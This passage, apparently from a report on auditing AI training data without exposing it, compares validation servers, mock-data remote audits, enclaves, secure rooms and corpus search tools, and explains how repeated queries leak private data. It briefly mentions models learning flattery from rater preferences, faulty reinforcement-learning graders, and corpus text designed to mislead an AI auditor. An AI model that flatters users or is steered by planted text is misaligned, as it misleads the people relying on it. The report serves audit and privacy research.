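A developer could run a validation server for its training corpus in the same way, with the auditor using a synthetic replica only to write code. In the flattery example, even if the replica showed no link between users' opinions and raters' choices, the auditor's code would return the true figures of 80 and 20 per cent when run on the real comparisons. The server could also search the whole corpus for a benchmark's questions and return a count.

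The main weakness for an auditor is having to write code without seeing real records. Suppose the auditor wants to find faulty graders in reinforcement learning exercises, but every grader in the replica works properly. The auditor's program might run on the real data without errors, yet miss most of the faulty graders and report a misleadingly low count. The auditor could reduce this risk by asking for a small random sample of both the records the program flagged and those it passed, and checking them by hand.

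A verification server returns less, reporting only how close the synthetic answer is to the real one. In the flattery example, the auditor would learn that the replica's correlation of zero was badly wrong, but not that the true value was 0.6. This would still help an auditor whose replica wrongly showed no racial disparity, because it would show that the replica could not be trusted on this point. But Stanley and Totty note that verification still takes staff time, makes researchers meet coding standards and wait in a queue, and leaks some private information. A data holder that has already run the code might as well consider releasing the real answer.

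### Remote audits with mock data

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has adapted this approach for AI companies. In its guide *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, the AI company loads its real data and a mock version onto a server. The auditor downloads the mock version, writes code against it and submits the code. If the company approves, the code runs on the real data and the auditor downloads the result. The guide's example uses records of what a model's users did, but OpenMined says the method can also cover training data.

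OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a pilot that did involve training data. OpenMined worked with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, to investigate a language model's non-public training dataset without revealing its contents. Demonstrating the method mattered more than the result of the particular test. The pilot is evidence that such an audit is technically possible, but weak evidence that a commercial developer would approve an unwelcome question, because EleutherAI both hosted the dataset and was a partner in the project.

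The company also reads the auditor's code before approving it, which is a problem if the code contains a secret benchmark. A secure enclave could help. This is a computer chip that hides data even from the machine's owner and can show both sides exactly which program it is running. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves. The evaluators, who included Singapore's AI safety institute, could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's responses.

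That was a test of a model, as was an earlier trial with the UK's AI safety institute, in which Anthropic supplied an open-source model in place of its own. But a similar arrangement could let an auditor search a corpus for the questions in a secret benchmark without showing the developer those questions. Both sides would still have to approve the program, and the auditor would need evidence that the developer had loaded the real corpus.

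### Secure rooms and search tools

In a secure room, the auditor works with the real data but cannot take it away. OpenMined describes the US government's research data centres, where approved researchers leave their electronics outside and analyse confidential files on a secure computer. Staff release the results only after a review. This arrangement would let an auditor of training data read records and notice something unexpected, which is difficult when every question has to be a program written in advance.

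Governments may be the most likely to get this kind of access. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave researchers at US and UK government institutes access to models, safety classifiers and training data so they could test how well the models withstood attacks.

A corpus of ten billion documents is too large for people to read, even in a secure room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests having a trusted AI system read the sensitive data and release only a harmless conclusion. The system could look for kinds of dangerous material that no keyword list covers, which would make it one of the few practical ways to check whether such material is absent. But a model capable enough for the task might be untrustworthy, and a document in the corpus could contain text designed to mislead it.

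Some developers publish the whole corpus, so anyone can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for text that matches a language model's answer. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them. To do this quickly, it uses an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. The tool can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions.

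The tool is much weaker when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did well with passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. In passages longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the text into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

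A match also isn't proof of cause, but it gives the auditor candidates to test by retraining or by estimating influence.

### What repeated queries can leak

Answers that are harmless on their own can be revealing when combined. If an auditor asks how many raters preferred flattery on medical questions, then asks the same about every rater except one, the difference between the two answers reveals the excluded rater's choice. This is one reason for a data holder to limit the amount of output and review earlier requests before approving a new one.

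Verification servers leak information more slowly. Suppose the share of flattering choices is 40, 45, 50 and 55 per cent in four replicas, and the server reports that only the 45 per cent figure is within 3 points of the real share. The auditor can then work out that the real share is between 43 and 47 per cent, although the server never released it.

A search tool for a private corpus could leak even more. If it reports whether an exact phrase occurs, someone who knows the sentence before a ten-digit phone number can find the number one digit at a time, trying up to ten values for each, in at most 100 searches. Refusals can also leak information. If a server refuses a question only when fewer than ten records match, the auditor can infer from a refusal that fewer than ten match.

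Differential privacy adds noise to each answer and can limit the total leak. Each answer has an epsilon, a bound on how much it can leak, and these values add up, so 20 answers with an epsilon of 0.5 each use a total of 10. The developer can set a limit in advance and stop answering when the auditor reaches it. This suits questions about how common something is, but not a search for one document, because the noise is meant to hide whether that document is present.

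Zero-knowledge proofs don't solve this problem. They hide everything except the answer, but the answers themselves can still add up.

### Who can refuse?

The methods differ in who controls access and in the questions they suit:

| Method | Who can refuse | What repeated use can leak | Questions it can help answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed random sample | The developer, but missing records count as failures | More real records with each draw | Prevalence; presence, if the item is drawn |
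| Zero-knowledge audit | The developer | Whatever the answers reveal together | All four in principle, but only small models so far |
| Validation server | Whoever holds the data | Facts about individual records | Prevalence; presence, if the rules allow; absence of material a program can recognise |
| Verification server | Whoever holds the data | Approximate real figures | Prevalence, as a check on a replica |
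| Remote audit with mock data | The developer, usually after reading the code | The same as a validation server, plus the auditor's methods | The same as a validation server; cause, if the developer also provides the model and computing power |
| Secure room | Whoever runs the room | What auditors remember, plus any results they take out | Prevalence and presence; clues about cause |
| Search of an open corpus | Nobody | Nothing that isn't already public | Presence of exact wording; clues about cause |

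Refusal matters more with an AI developer than with the Census Bureau. The bureau has no obvious stake in whether a study finds that the minimum wage raises teenagers' pay. A developer that receives a query about poisoned data or stolen books can see how the answer might hurt it, and can cite privacy or trade secrets to justify refusing. If the developer approved only queries unlikely to hurt it, auditors would get a misleading picture even if the validation server returned accurate results.

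An auditor can reduce this problem by agreeing with the developer in advance on the grounds for refusal, and by publishing the questions the developer refused. A regulator could go further and let an independent body decide on refusals. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), which describes OpenMined's work with the UK institute and its work on social media recommendations, advises policymakers to strengthen researchers' legal position.

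If the developer refuses every request for data, the auditor can still test the model. *Private Training Set Inspection in MLaaS* (Xu, 2023) describes a way to use only the model's outputs to estimate how diverse and fair a hidden training set is. The auditor trains similar models on other data and uses them to work out which people or sources probably contributed to the hidden set. This requires a random sample from the population that the hidden data came from, which Xu acknowledges an auditor may not be able to get.
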